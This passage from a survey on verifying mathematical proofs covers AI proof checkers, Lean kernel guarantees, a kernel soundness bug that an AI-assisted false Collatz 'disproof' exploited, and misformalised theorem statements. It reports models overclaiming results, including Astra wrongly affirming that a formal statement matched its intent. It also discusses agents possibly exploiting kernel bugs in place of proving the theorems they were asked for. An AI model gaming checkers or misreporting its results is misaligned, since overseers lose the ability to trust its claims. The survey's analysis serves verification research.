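Extra votes soon stop helping, because they only give a more precise estimate of how often the model rejects each proof. Suppose it rejects a certain valid proof 30% of the time and a certain invalid one 20% of the time. Enough votes will let us estimate both rates precisely, but no threshold will reject the invalid proof and keep the valid one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect on research-level proofs. With false rejections limited to 5%, 16 votes and 64 votes each caught 35.6% of the invalid proofs.

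### Finding errors and confirming them

Nie and colleagues designed OSVerify around the idea that it is easier to confirm a specific error than to find one. OSVerify therefore gives the two jobs to separate model calls:

1. A model splits the proof in two and then splits each half again. Together with the whole proof and the two halves, this gives up to seven pieces to examine.
2. The proposer looks at each piece, with the full proof still in view, and lists possible errors. For each one it gives the location and explains why the error might invalidate the proof. It should miss as little as possible, so false alarms are acceptable at this stage.
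3. The validator receives one proposed error at a time. It decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it is minor or substantial. It does this 16 times for each error.
4. Each error's score is the share of "substantial" verdicts, and the proof's score is the highest score of any of its errors. OSVerify rejects the proof if that score reaches a threshold.

The last step explains much of the difference from voting. Suppose a judge notices an error in only one reading out of ten, but almost every judge confirms it once somebody points it out. Under voting, about nine votes in ten are "pass", so the proof passes. In OSVerify, the proposer has to notice the error only once. With seven independent 10% chances, it does so about 52% of the time, and the validator then almost always confirms the error.

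The objective, as in the first section, is to maximise TNR while keeping FNR at or below a fixed limit. It caps false rejections but not false acceptances because valid solutions to hard problems are rare, so a false rejection may lose a discovery, while a false acceptance only wastes an expert's time. This reasoning assumes that an expert will read every proof that passes. For someone in Weinhold's position, who has no such reader, false acceptance is the more serious mistake, and a different objective would make sense.

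The hardest of the three test sets, FirstProof-Eval, contains 94 solutions to the first twenty First Proof problems, of which people had labelled 59 invalid and 35 valid. Nie and colleagues used a weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate a checker that could not reliably solve the problems itself. With the false rejection limit at 5%, voting rejected 35.9% of the invalid proofs and OSVerify rejected 58.0%. (The voting figure differs slightly from the 35.6% above because it is an average over many random draws of 16 votes.) A single judge could not meet the limit because it rejected too many valid proofs and has no threshold to adjust.

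Nie and colleagues then trained the validator on 1,687 proposed errors, none of them from First Proof, and rewarded it for classifying each one correctly. This raised the share of invalid proofs rejected to 62.3%.

These percentages are less exact than they look. With 35 valid proofs, a 5% limit allows only one false rejection, because two would be 5.7%. Nie and colleagues also chose each method's threshold on the same proofs they used to measure it, which inflates both methods' results. They then ran a stricter comparison on problems from the Putnam, a university competition, using thresholds set on 100 other valid proofs. Voting rejected none of the 58 invalid proofs, while OSVerify rejected 45 of them and 2 of the 50 valid ones. OSVerify's advantage therefore does not come only from the choice of threshold, at least on competition problems.

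### How much reading a checker saves

Nie and colleagues measure the benefit as the number of accepted proofs an expert has to read for each valid proof kept. Let p be the share of incoming proofs that are valid. Out of N proofs, the checker keeps Np(1 − FNR) valid ones and lets through N(1 − p)(1 − TNR) invalid ones. Dividing the total by the number of valid ones gives

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / [p(1 − FNR)].

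Suppose that p is 0.05 and FNR is 0.05. Then 1 − p and 1 − FNR are both 0.95 and cancel, which leaves 1 + 20(1 − TNR). With the results from FirstProof-Eval, the expert's workload is as follows:

| Checker | Invalid proofs rejected | Proofs read per valid one kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 |
| Voting | 35.9% | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 9.4 |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 62.3% | 8.5 |

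The best checker cuts the expert's reading by more than half. But 7.5 of the 8.5 proofs that remain are invalid, so about 88% of the proofs it accepts are wrong. For half of the accepted proofs to be valid, the checker would have to reject 95% of invalid proofs. If half of the incoming proofs were valid, the expert would read only 1.7 proofs per valid one with voting and 1.4 with OSVerify.

When a proof-writing system keeps trying until its checker approves, a larger share of the accepted proofs are invalid. If the checker accepts 42% of invalid proofs, as OSVerify did in this test, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of five different invalid attempts passes is 1 − 0.58⁵, or about 93%. Liu warns that in systems that reuse accepted lemmas, a weak checker ruins the run because false lemmas accumulate.

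### Why twelve checks may be little better than one

Suppose twelve checkers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, an error escapes all twelve with probability 0.3¹², or about one in two million. Now suppose that one error in ten is undetectable to all of them, and that each independently misses two ninths of the rest. Each checker still misses 10% + 90% × 2/9 = 30% of errors, so testing them one at a time would not distinguish the two cases. But about a tenth of all errors now escape all twelve, and adding a hundred more checkers of the same kind would not catch them.

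MathErrataBench helps show which case is closer to reality. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes this benchmark of 200 mathematics preprints, most of them in numerical analysis. The preprints contain 717 known issues, most of which their authors corrected in later versions. For example, one preprint has a theorem that a method's error shrinks like h⁴ as the step size h goes to zero, but the calculation gives only h³. Eleven models each read every preprint once and listed the issues they found. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the known issues, the next best model found 54.1%, and the weakest found 21.6%.

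All eleven models missed the same 72 of the 717 issues, or one in ten. If their misses were independent, we would expect them all to miss fewer than one, since the product of their miss rates is about 0.0008. Some issues are harder for every model, which limits the benefit of adding checkers just as a shared blind spot would. Of the 72 missed issues, 57 were minor and only one was serious. A better checker was also more useful than a larger group, since GPT-6 Astra alone found more issues (555) than the six open-weight models together (526).

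Research in other subjects suggests that AI checkers may miss the same errors partly because they learned the same conventions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) put 198 science questions to a panel of models and examined the six that every model got wrong with the same answer. Four were genuine shared errors, and each came from a common convention or rule of thumb. On a chemistry question, every model gave heat per mole because people usually report it that way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge made mistakes in the same places when grading work against a marking guide. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence if they learned the same habits. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) adds that a shared error may be internally consistent, in which case a search for contradictions will not reveal it.

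### The Manin constant and other drafts

One example from research concerns the Manin constant, a whole number attached to an elliptic curve (a curve defined by a cubic equation). Mathematicians have conjectured for more than fifty years that, for a suitable choice of curve, this number is always 1. *On The Manin Constant* (2026) reports that in October Ping Nie, who had never studied number theory, asked ChatGPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 to prove the conjecture. The models claimed success, but the researchers saw that they had proved only that the constant divides a certain other number. After more rounds of prompting, ChatGPT-6 Pro produced a proof of the full conjecture.

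A co-author then ran twelve independent AI checks, and all twelve passed. The paper lists GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as the checkers, and Liu adds Claude Fable 5.1. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found a mistake that these checks had missed in an early draft, and suggested fixes for the three places it affected. According to Nie and colleagues, human readers had missed it too. A later OSVerify run with GPT-6 Astra found nothing more.

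Twelve independent checks, each with a 30% chance of detecting the mistake, would all have missed it with probability 0.7¹², or about 1.4%. Either the mistake was much harder to detect than the 30% figure assumes, or the checks tended to miss the same kinds of mistake. One draft is not enough to decide between these explanations.

Liu describes a similar case, in which GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof that two bases from representation theory coincide. Another AI system reviewed the draft, and OSVerify then caught a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three further AI reviews found no problem. OSVerify then found a second error that broke the proof again.

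OSVerify also found a non-trivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, including papers on unit distances and on the Kakeya problem in four dimensions. OpenAI's internal models had missed these mistakes, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions of all eleven papers survived revision. The validator's distinction between minor and substantial errors therefore matters, because a checker that rejects every paper with a real mistake would have rejected all eleven.

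OSVerify's developers report all of these cases, and one of them, Liu, also co-wrote the Manin constant paper. Experts confirmed the errors in the preprints, so there is little reason to doubt them. But the developers chose which cases to describe, and successful cases don't show how often OSVerify raises false alarms on research papers or passes a draft with a serious error.

### Smaller questions

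Other methods improve on a plain judge by asking narrower questions. In pseudo-formalisation, a language model rewrites a proof as separate modules in ordinary prose, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks one module at a time, assuming that the results that module uses from other modules are correct. A final call combines the objections into a verdict. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a solution to an Olympiad problem. An early step shows that a set cannot contain both d and −d, but a later lemma treats this as proof that all its non-zero members have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The checker flagged the error when given the lemma and the earlier result side by side in a short text.

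Barkallah and colleagues tested pseudo-formalisation on 16 solutions from First Proof's second batch, in which referees had identified 24 errors. In a single run with GPT-5.5, it found 66% of the errors and a plain judge found 54%. About three quarters of the objections from either method matched an error the referees had found. Repeated runs raised pseudo-formalisation's share to 71% but hardly changed the plain judge's. The difference in a single run is about three errors, so this test alone is weak evidence. A larger test used a smaller model on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected errors. Pseudo-formalisation did better there too, but even after eight runs both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors.

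If rewriting a proof into modules changes the argument, the checker may approve something other than the original proof, much as a proof assistant can accept a proof of a misformalised statement. Barkallah and colleagues reduce this risk by having a model compare the two versions and correct any differences, but they say a faithful rewrite is not trivial to produce.

Narrower questions also helped with grading. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues took correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should lose specific marks. Two experts and 14 models graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The study measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for identical grades and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It squares the difference between two grades, so a gap of four marks counts sixteen times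 as much as a gap of one.

The two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. Every model stayed below 0.70 even with a correct solution and a marking scheme. Without these aids, which a researcher checking a new theorem would not have, the best model reached only 0.53. Majority voting over 16 attempts improved on a single attempt by only about 5%, partly because the study's researchers had set the models to vary little between attempts.

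Ospanov and colleagues got a larger gain for some models from a different procedure. The model writes a defence of each possible grade, then repeatedly judges how fair the defences are, making more attempts where it is unsure. For Gemini 3 Pro, agreement rose from 0.45 under voting to 0.63, but for DeepSeek V4 Flash it rose only from 0.64 to 0.66. As in OSVerify, the model has a concrete claim to assess. The procedure needs a correct solution and a marking scheme, so it does not work for open problems.

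### Errors in human papers

AI checkers had little success with published papers as recently as 2025. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models that year on 83 papers from several sciences, which contained 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model found 21.1% of these errors, and only 6.1% of its objections, about one in 16, matched a known error.

By autumn 2026 an ordinary chatbot could help a mathematician find mistakes in published papers. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen papers in his own areas. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. Some of the published theorems had counterexamples. One mistake was in his own 2023 paper, where the proof of a theorem wrongly described the kernels of certain maps, though the theorem still seems to be true.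 His co-author had pointed out the same problem a few months earlier.

Five correct flags out of five is a good record, but the sample is small. A checker whose flags are right only 55% of the time would get all five right about once in twenty tries. Castillo-Ramirez also does not know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers. He values the method mainly because a flag is quick to check. If someone says that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, he can confirm it in minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

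Authors can also use AI to check a paper before they release it. *Invariant Primes in Lubin-Tate Space and Hovey-Strickland at Every Height* (2026) says that ChatGPT found a gap in the author's proof and suggested a repair, which the author rewrote and checked. The gap was at a step that passes from infinitely many coordinates to jets, the cut-off power series that also appeared in the Miyaoka–Mori proof.

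### What AI checkers and people each miss

In these examples, AI checkers found mistakes in technical steps that are tedious to check. A program can examine every step with the same prompt and repeat the check after each revision. AI checkers are therefore useful alongside expert readers, who are most likely to miss errors in routine work.

People still do better than AI systems at finding faults in what a text claims. On MathErrataBench, the average model found 50% of the issues in formal results but only 35% of the places where the prose claimed more than the mathematics supported. One paper, for example, claimed faster than linear convergence but proved only a linear rate. Of these 131 overclaims, 21 were found by no model. In the Manin constant project, people noticed that the models had proved a weaker theorem than the one they announced. To catch this kind of error in their First Proof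 test, Barkallah and colleagues added a separate step that checks only whether the theorem in the proof matches the problem.

People and AI checkers both have trouble with omitted steps. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examined 17 disagreements between its AI verifier and GPT-5.4. The verifier was wrong in 13 of them, and in 10 of those it had accepted a solution that lacked an important step. Most of these solutions used a technique that could plausibly have worked if completed. Some mathematicians in the calculus study were similarly permissive, so a human reader and an AI checker may both accept the same incomplete solution.

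Errors that AI checkers miss are easier to measure than errors that people miss, because most benchmarks consist of errors that people found. If an AI checker reports a real error that the referees overlooked, a benchmark based on their reports counts it as a false alarm. MathErrataBench avoids this by not penalising extra reports, but that favours models that report a lot. GPT-6 Astra listed about 15 issues per paper, or roughly 3,000 in all, and found 555 of the known errors. The score does not show how many of the other issues were real errors.

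Human labels can also be wrong. Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify, a set of AI-written competition solutions that mathematicians with PhD-level training had labelled step by step, and found that five of the 42 solutions labelled valid were invalid. One of the five includes the false claim that if a rectangle is divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, every cut must run all the way across. A counterexample is a square cut in half horizontally, with only the bottom half then cut vertically. No three of the pieces share a corner, but the vertical cut stops in the middle of the square. A checker that rejected only these five solutions would have made no mistakes, but its false rejection rate under the original labels would have been 12%.

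## What a proof assistant guarantees

Human readers and AI checkers can both accept a proof with a missing step, and two of them can disagree about the same proof. A proof assistant makes both problems much less likely, because its kernel applies fixed rules to every step, however routine, and anyone who runs it on the same file should get the same result. That result still depends on the software and definitions being correct.

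### From source code to accepted theorem

The proof of `second_of_two`, the theorem from the first section that q is true if p and q both are, is short enough to follow in full. It consists of two tactics, `intro h` and `exact h.right`.

The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes the stages. A parser turns the text into a tree of symbols. The elaborator then expands abbreviations, runs the tactics and translates the result into Lean's core language, which is much simpler than the language people write in. Here `intro h` begins a function with input h, and `exact h.right` supplies its output. Together they produce this proof term:

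```
fun (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) => And.right h
```

The kernel receives the statement and the term, and independently computes what the term proves. Since h is a proof of "p and q", `And.right h` is a proof of q, so the whole function proves, for any p and q, that "p and q" implies q. The kernel compares this with the declared statement. They match, so it accepts the theorem, and later proofs can cite it. A term with `And.left` in place of `And.right` would prove p instead of q, and the comparison would fail.

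The match does not have to be letter for letter, because the kernel can unfold definitions and calculate. For example, it treats 2 + 2 and 4 as the same number. Long proofs work the same way, but their terms are larger and cite many earlier theorems.

It remains to find out what the theorem assumes. Authors can declare axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through earlier lemmas. For `second_of_two` the list is empty. Three axioms are standard in Lean:

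- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal once we have grouped objects into classes.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that has one.

The list also shows unfinished work. If an earlier lemma uses `sorry`, the final theorem can look complete in the editor, but its list will include an axiom called `sorryAx`.

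### What acceptance establishes

If the kernel accepts a proof that uses only the standard axioms, the formal statement follows from those axioms by the rules of Lean's logic. That conclusion depends on a trusted base with four parts:

- Lean's logic must not allow anyone to prove a contradiction. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which translates a closely related logic into ordinary set theory with extra axioms about very large sets.
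- The kernel must apply that logic correctly, and so must the compiler, operating system and hardware that run it.
- The axioms must be acceptable.
- The definitions and the formal statement must express what the mathematicians meant.

This list excludes tactics and the AI system that wrote the code. A reader can rely on the kernel's check without knowing how the system found the proof or whether it usually makes mistakes.

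Lean source files need more caution, because they are programs that can do anything on the computer that builds them. For example, one could change the notation so that a familiar statement means something else, or add a theorem without sending it to the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. It counts every AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed as malicious. The manual describes four checks, each stronger than the one before:

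| Check | What it adds protection against |
|---|---|
| A double tick beside the theorem in the editor | An unfinished proof, `sorry` in the theorem itself, honest bugs in tactics |
| `#print axioms` | `sorry` in earlier lemmas, extra axioms |
| A separate program that replays the stored proofs through the kernel | Code that adds theorems without a kernel check |
| Comparator | Code that changes what the statement means or tampers with the user's computer |

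To use comparator, the user writes the statement in a separate "challenge" file and leaves the proof as `sorry`. The user also gives the theorem's name and a list of permitted axioms, according to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and exports it as plain data. It then checks that the proved statement is the one in the challenge file and runs the kernel on the exported proof. The Lean Language Reference now recommends this procedure for any proof that might be malicious.

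### A false proof that two kernels accepted

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a copy of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. But the disproof was invalid, as Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

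The fault concerned data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. To handle such a type, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type. This step dropped some parameters, and the kernel never checked them. If one of them was a meaningless expression, the kernel could accept a proof of `False`, from which every statement follows. Lean's elaborator would normally have caught the expression, but the disproof sent the definition straight to the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

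Nanoda checked the parameter that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated fault made it accept this expression. Bailey's project had already fixed that fault, and the disproof passed only because Kumar's copy was a week old. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the public report about nanoda.

De Moura concludes that independent kernels still work, since the disproof needed two distinct faults. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, is more sceptical. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted. He blames designs that put too much into the kernel. In the older design he prefers, the programming language ensures that only a few basic functions can create theorems, and the system does not need to store proof terms.

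An up-to-date nanoda should have rejected the disproof, so the incident supports de Moura's conclusion. But it also shows that one file can exploit faults in two kernels at once. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official one because its author had ported that part of the code.

Lean's developers responded by building kernels that come with proofs of their reliability. Claude wrote the first, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory. In that interpretation, `False` is the empty set and a proof of `False` would have to be an element of it, so con-leche can never accept such a proof. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using fewer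 instructions than the official kernel.

The remaining assumptions are that the set theory is consistent and that the official kernel made no mistake when it checked the proof about con-leche. The second assumption is partly circular, but a wrong proof could have passed only by hitting a fault in the official kernel, by accident or design. A bug in Lean's compiler could also make con-leche misbehave. To guard against that, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm.

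Developers can now choose from 36 Lean checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that the worry about AI agents looking for kernel bugs, instead of proving what they were asked to prove, is still theoretical. He had not seen an agent try this unless somebody told it to.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. For s greater than 1, it is the sum

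ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to every complex number except s = 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

Levent Alpöge made his proof public on 20 November 2026. It covers both this hypothesis and a generalisation to related functions. The release consisted of a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, about seven times the size of Mathlib. The note does not contain the proof, and Alpöge wrote in it that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), which would take a referee 34 years to read at twenty pages a day.

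Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted four questions on Xena to ask about any theorem that somebody says Lean has checked. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how people answered them for Alpöge's library in about a day.

Buzzard begins by asking whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Alpöge used Mathlib's existing definition, `RiemannHypothesis`, rather than writing his own. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it years earlier. It states that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

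Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, found a way to rely less on Mathlib's definition of ζ. As *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* recounts, he combined the result with formal proofs that the hypothesis is equivalent to certain inequalities about whole numbers. One of them, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, is

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) · ln Hₙ for every positive whole number n,

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 6 the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12 and the right side is about 12.83. The zeta function does not appear in this inequality, so a mistake in its definition could not change what the inequality means.

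The next step is to check that the code compiles, which can be difficult for a very large library. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He refused to say anything about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof.

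Buzzard also asks whether the code proves the right statement. A library of 175,187 files could redefine a term in an obscure place or use a lookalike character, so that the last line looks right but means something else. The guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* warns about both tricks, which a basic kernel does not detect. Volunteers therefore wrote a short file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a similar tool in con-leche confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly this statement.

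Buzzard's remaining question is whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, replayed all 175,187 files through Lean's official kernel. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the library's five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. Nanoda then checked the 1,484,729 declarations behind those theorems and found no errors. Con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers also accepted the proof. These checkers worked on the exported data, so malicious code in the source files could not interfere.

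On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof are correct. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's library, endorsed the certification. Nobody had read the whole proof by then, and mathematicians began trying to understand it only after it was certified.

Some of these checks are less independent than they look. Claude helped to find the proof and write its Lean code, and it also wrote con-leche. Rubinstein used Claude to run his tests. But people wrote the official kernel and nanoda, and Rubinstein published his scripts so that others could repeat his work. Someone who doubts Claude can ignore everything it contributed to the checking and still have two kernels that accept the proof.

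A proof written in ordinary prose has no comparable test. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without Lean. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. If the draft had been correct, those readers could not have certified it in a day, because failing to find an error in 940 pages is only weak evidence that there is none.

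The release also has to be complete. Another proof, by Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, appeared the same day and shows that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can become infinite in finite time. It came with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but Liu notes that Buckmaster and Alpöge had not released the proof's numerical part, so outsiders could not yet repeat the whole check.

### Gaps that readers could not locate

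The magic-square proof mentioned earlier shows how formalisation can reveal a gap. In a magic square, every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, wrote a sixty-page proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The journal's reviewer did not look for an error, explaining that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a subtle mistake and that Fukui's was unlikely to be an exception.

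Fukui had never used Lean, so AI coding agents did most of the typing. His argument was an induction on k, the number of different primes that divide the entries and leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Lean accepted the cases up to k = 2. For larger k, the proof required that certain expressions never take square values, but the manuscript showed only that they are not squares as polynomials, which is a weaker property. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but at t = 3/4 it equals 25/16, the square of 5/4.

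Fukui, not Lean, identified the mistake. For Lean's kernel to accept the last step, he had to state the missing claim as a separate hypothesis, and he then saw that nothing in his sixty pages proved it. Lean confirmed only that the theorem follows from this hypothesis. The theorem may still be true, since nobody has shown that a square contradicting it exists.

In an informal proof, a phrase such as "by a standard argument" can hide a gap like this. In Lean, the author has to prove the claim, assume it openly or write `sorry`, and a reader can see which. The same requirement would have exposed many of the errors in earlier sections. For example, Chang's false lemma about Collatz sequences covered only some bursts, and Lean would have required a proof for the others. An invented citation fails immediately, because a Lean proof can only use theorems that exist in its libraries.

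Formalisation can also settle whether a proof is correct when it is too long for readers to check. The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18, or about 74%, of space. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees said they were "99% certain" but could not check all the computations. The journal published the main paper in 2005 with that caveat. By then Hales had started a project to formalise the whole proof. The project finished in August 2014, and the formal proof includes the computations that the referees could not check.

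### Who formalises, and at what cost

Until recently, people did nearly all of this work by hand. The Kepler proof took Hales and his colleagues about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. For the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out, organisers mapped out the statements to prove, and software engineers volunteered to prove them a few hours at a time on weekends. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) quotes a leader of the project describing its progress as slow but sure.

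In September 2025 Math Inc. used AI to formalise the prime number theorem, though people had to step in whenever the system got stuck. By January 2026 an AI system had turned large parts of a topology textbook into 130,000 lines of formal proof in two weeks. In September Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, largely without help. Buzzard had begun a five-year project in 2024 to do the same.

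Line counts exaggerate the difference in speed, because AI systems write long code. Math Inc. produced about 500,000 lines for a theorem on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, later pruned to about 200,000. Five days after Alpöge's release, a rewrite proved the same five theorems in 112,827 lines, roughly 1/150 of the original length. Six kernels had accepted the rewrite by the next day.

Formalising an ordinary paper is still expensive. The Miyaoka–Mori formalisation cost almost $50,000, far more than most mathematicians could spend on checking one article. A kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, but people decide which proofs to run. The Riemann hypothesis attracted dozens of volunteers with powerful computers, and Fukui doubts whether an unknown author would have had the same help.

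Some subjects also lack definitions. Mathlib has over 100,000 definitions, but not all those needed to state the Hodge conjecture. Xena describes a formal statement of the conjecture that takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions behind its statement are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. They include most of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

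The blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that proofs in theoretical computer science grow unusually long when people formalise them, which would explain why Lean contained few of them. The ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version is called the de Bruijn factor. AI systems may make a high factor less of an obstacle. In August 2026 OpenAI released results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and Liu reports that all ten came with Lean code.

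Faster formalisation could also add bad definitions to shared libraries. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large, coordinated effort but are deeply concerned by calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible. They think such haste would probably do lasting damage. The kernel can reject a faulty proof before it does much harm, but a faulty definition can pass the kernel and change the meaning of every later theorem that uses it.

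## When the formal statement is not the intended one

A proof can pass the kernel and still establish the wrong theorem. One way this happens is that a hypothesis describes something that does not exist:

```
theorem two_eq_three (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : 2 = 3 := by
  exact absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

The theorem is that if some natural number n is less than 0, then 2 = 3. No natural number is less than 0, so the theorem is true but covers no cases. Mathematicians call such a theorem vacuous. In the proof, h is the assumption that n is less than 0, `Nat.not_lt_zero n` shows that it is not, and `absurd` derives the conclusion from the contradiction. The same proof would work for any other conclusion.

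The problem is harder to see in real collections. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) describe a combinatorics problem in which N had to be the smallest period of a sequence. The Lean version required that no natural number smaller than N be a period. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and every sequence repeats after 0 steps. No positive N could meet the condition, so a prover could deduce anything from it.

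A statement can also change its meaning because of a convention:

```
theorem never_negative (a b : ℕ) : 0 ≤ a - b := by
  exact Nat.zero_le (a - b)
```

This theorem is true in Lean because subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number, so 2 − 3 is 0. A reader may take it to mean that a − b is never negative in ordinary arithmetic, which is false for 2 − 3. The same convention makes some statements that are true in ordinary arithmetic false in Lean. One is (a − b) + b = a, which fails for a = 2 and b = 3 because the left side is 0 + 3 = 3. Writing ℤ (the integers) in place of ℕ restores ordinary subtraction.

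Lean also defines division by zero as 0, so 1/x = 0 has the solution x = 0 in Lean's real numbers. It likewise defines the least element of an empty set of natural numbers as 0. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) defines n as the least natural number that is not a sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, since every natural number is itself plus 0, but Lean sets n to 0 and accepts theorems about it.

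### Where the meaning can change

The most direct gap is between the intended problem and the formal statement. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes one in a Lean project about sets of numbers with no three equally spaced members. The original theorem has a constant c that is the same for every set A and every size N, but in the Lean version c may depend on A and N. This can make a claim much weaker. For example, no positive c satisfies 1/N ≥ c for every positive whole number N, but if c may depend on N, then c = 1/N works.

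Sometimes the formal statement leaves out part of the result. OpenAI's October release includes a counterexample to a conjecture of Kaplansky about group rings. A known theorem implies that the group in the counterexample is also non-sofic, which roughly means that finite permutations cannot approximate it. *What the Machine Invented* notes that the Lean statement does not include non-soficity.

Errors in a Lean statement can come from the original text as well as from the translation. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public repository of Lean statements run by Google DeepMind, distinguishes three sources of error. The translator may misrepresent a clear statement, the original may leave out a detail that experts take for granted, or the original may be wrong. The second problem is common in published theorems. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised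 theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, mention a theorem whose upper bound contains the logarithm of a number ℓ. The theorem is false when ℓ = 1, because the bound is then zero, but the published version does not state that ℓ must be at least 2.

The definitions in the Lean code can also differ from the ones a reader expects. One of OpenAI's October papers proves the existence of a certain two-dimensional shape built by gluing triangles together. The Lean theorem is a single line, `theorem main : MainStatement`, so what it proves depends entirely on the definition of `MainStatement`. In *MechAlign*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) traced that definition to a type called `FiniteComplex`, which contains a list of faces and a number n that counts the shape's corners. Nothing in the definition limits the shape's dimension, so Lean checked that a shape with the other properties exists,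 but not that it is two-dimensional. OpenAI acknowledges this in its notes on the code. Its model Astra, which had access to the whole project, still reported that the formal statement matched the intended one.

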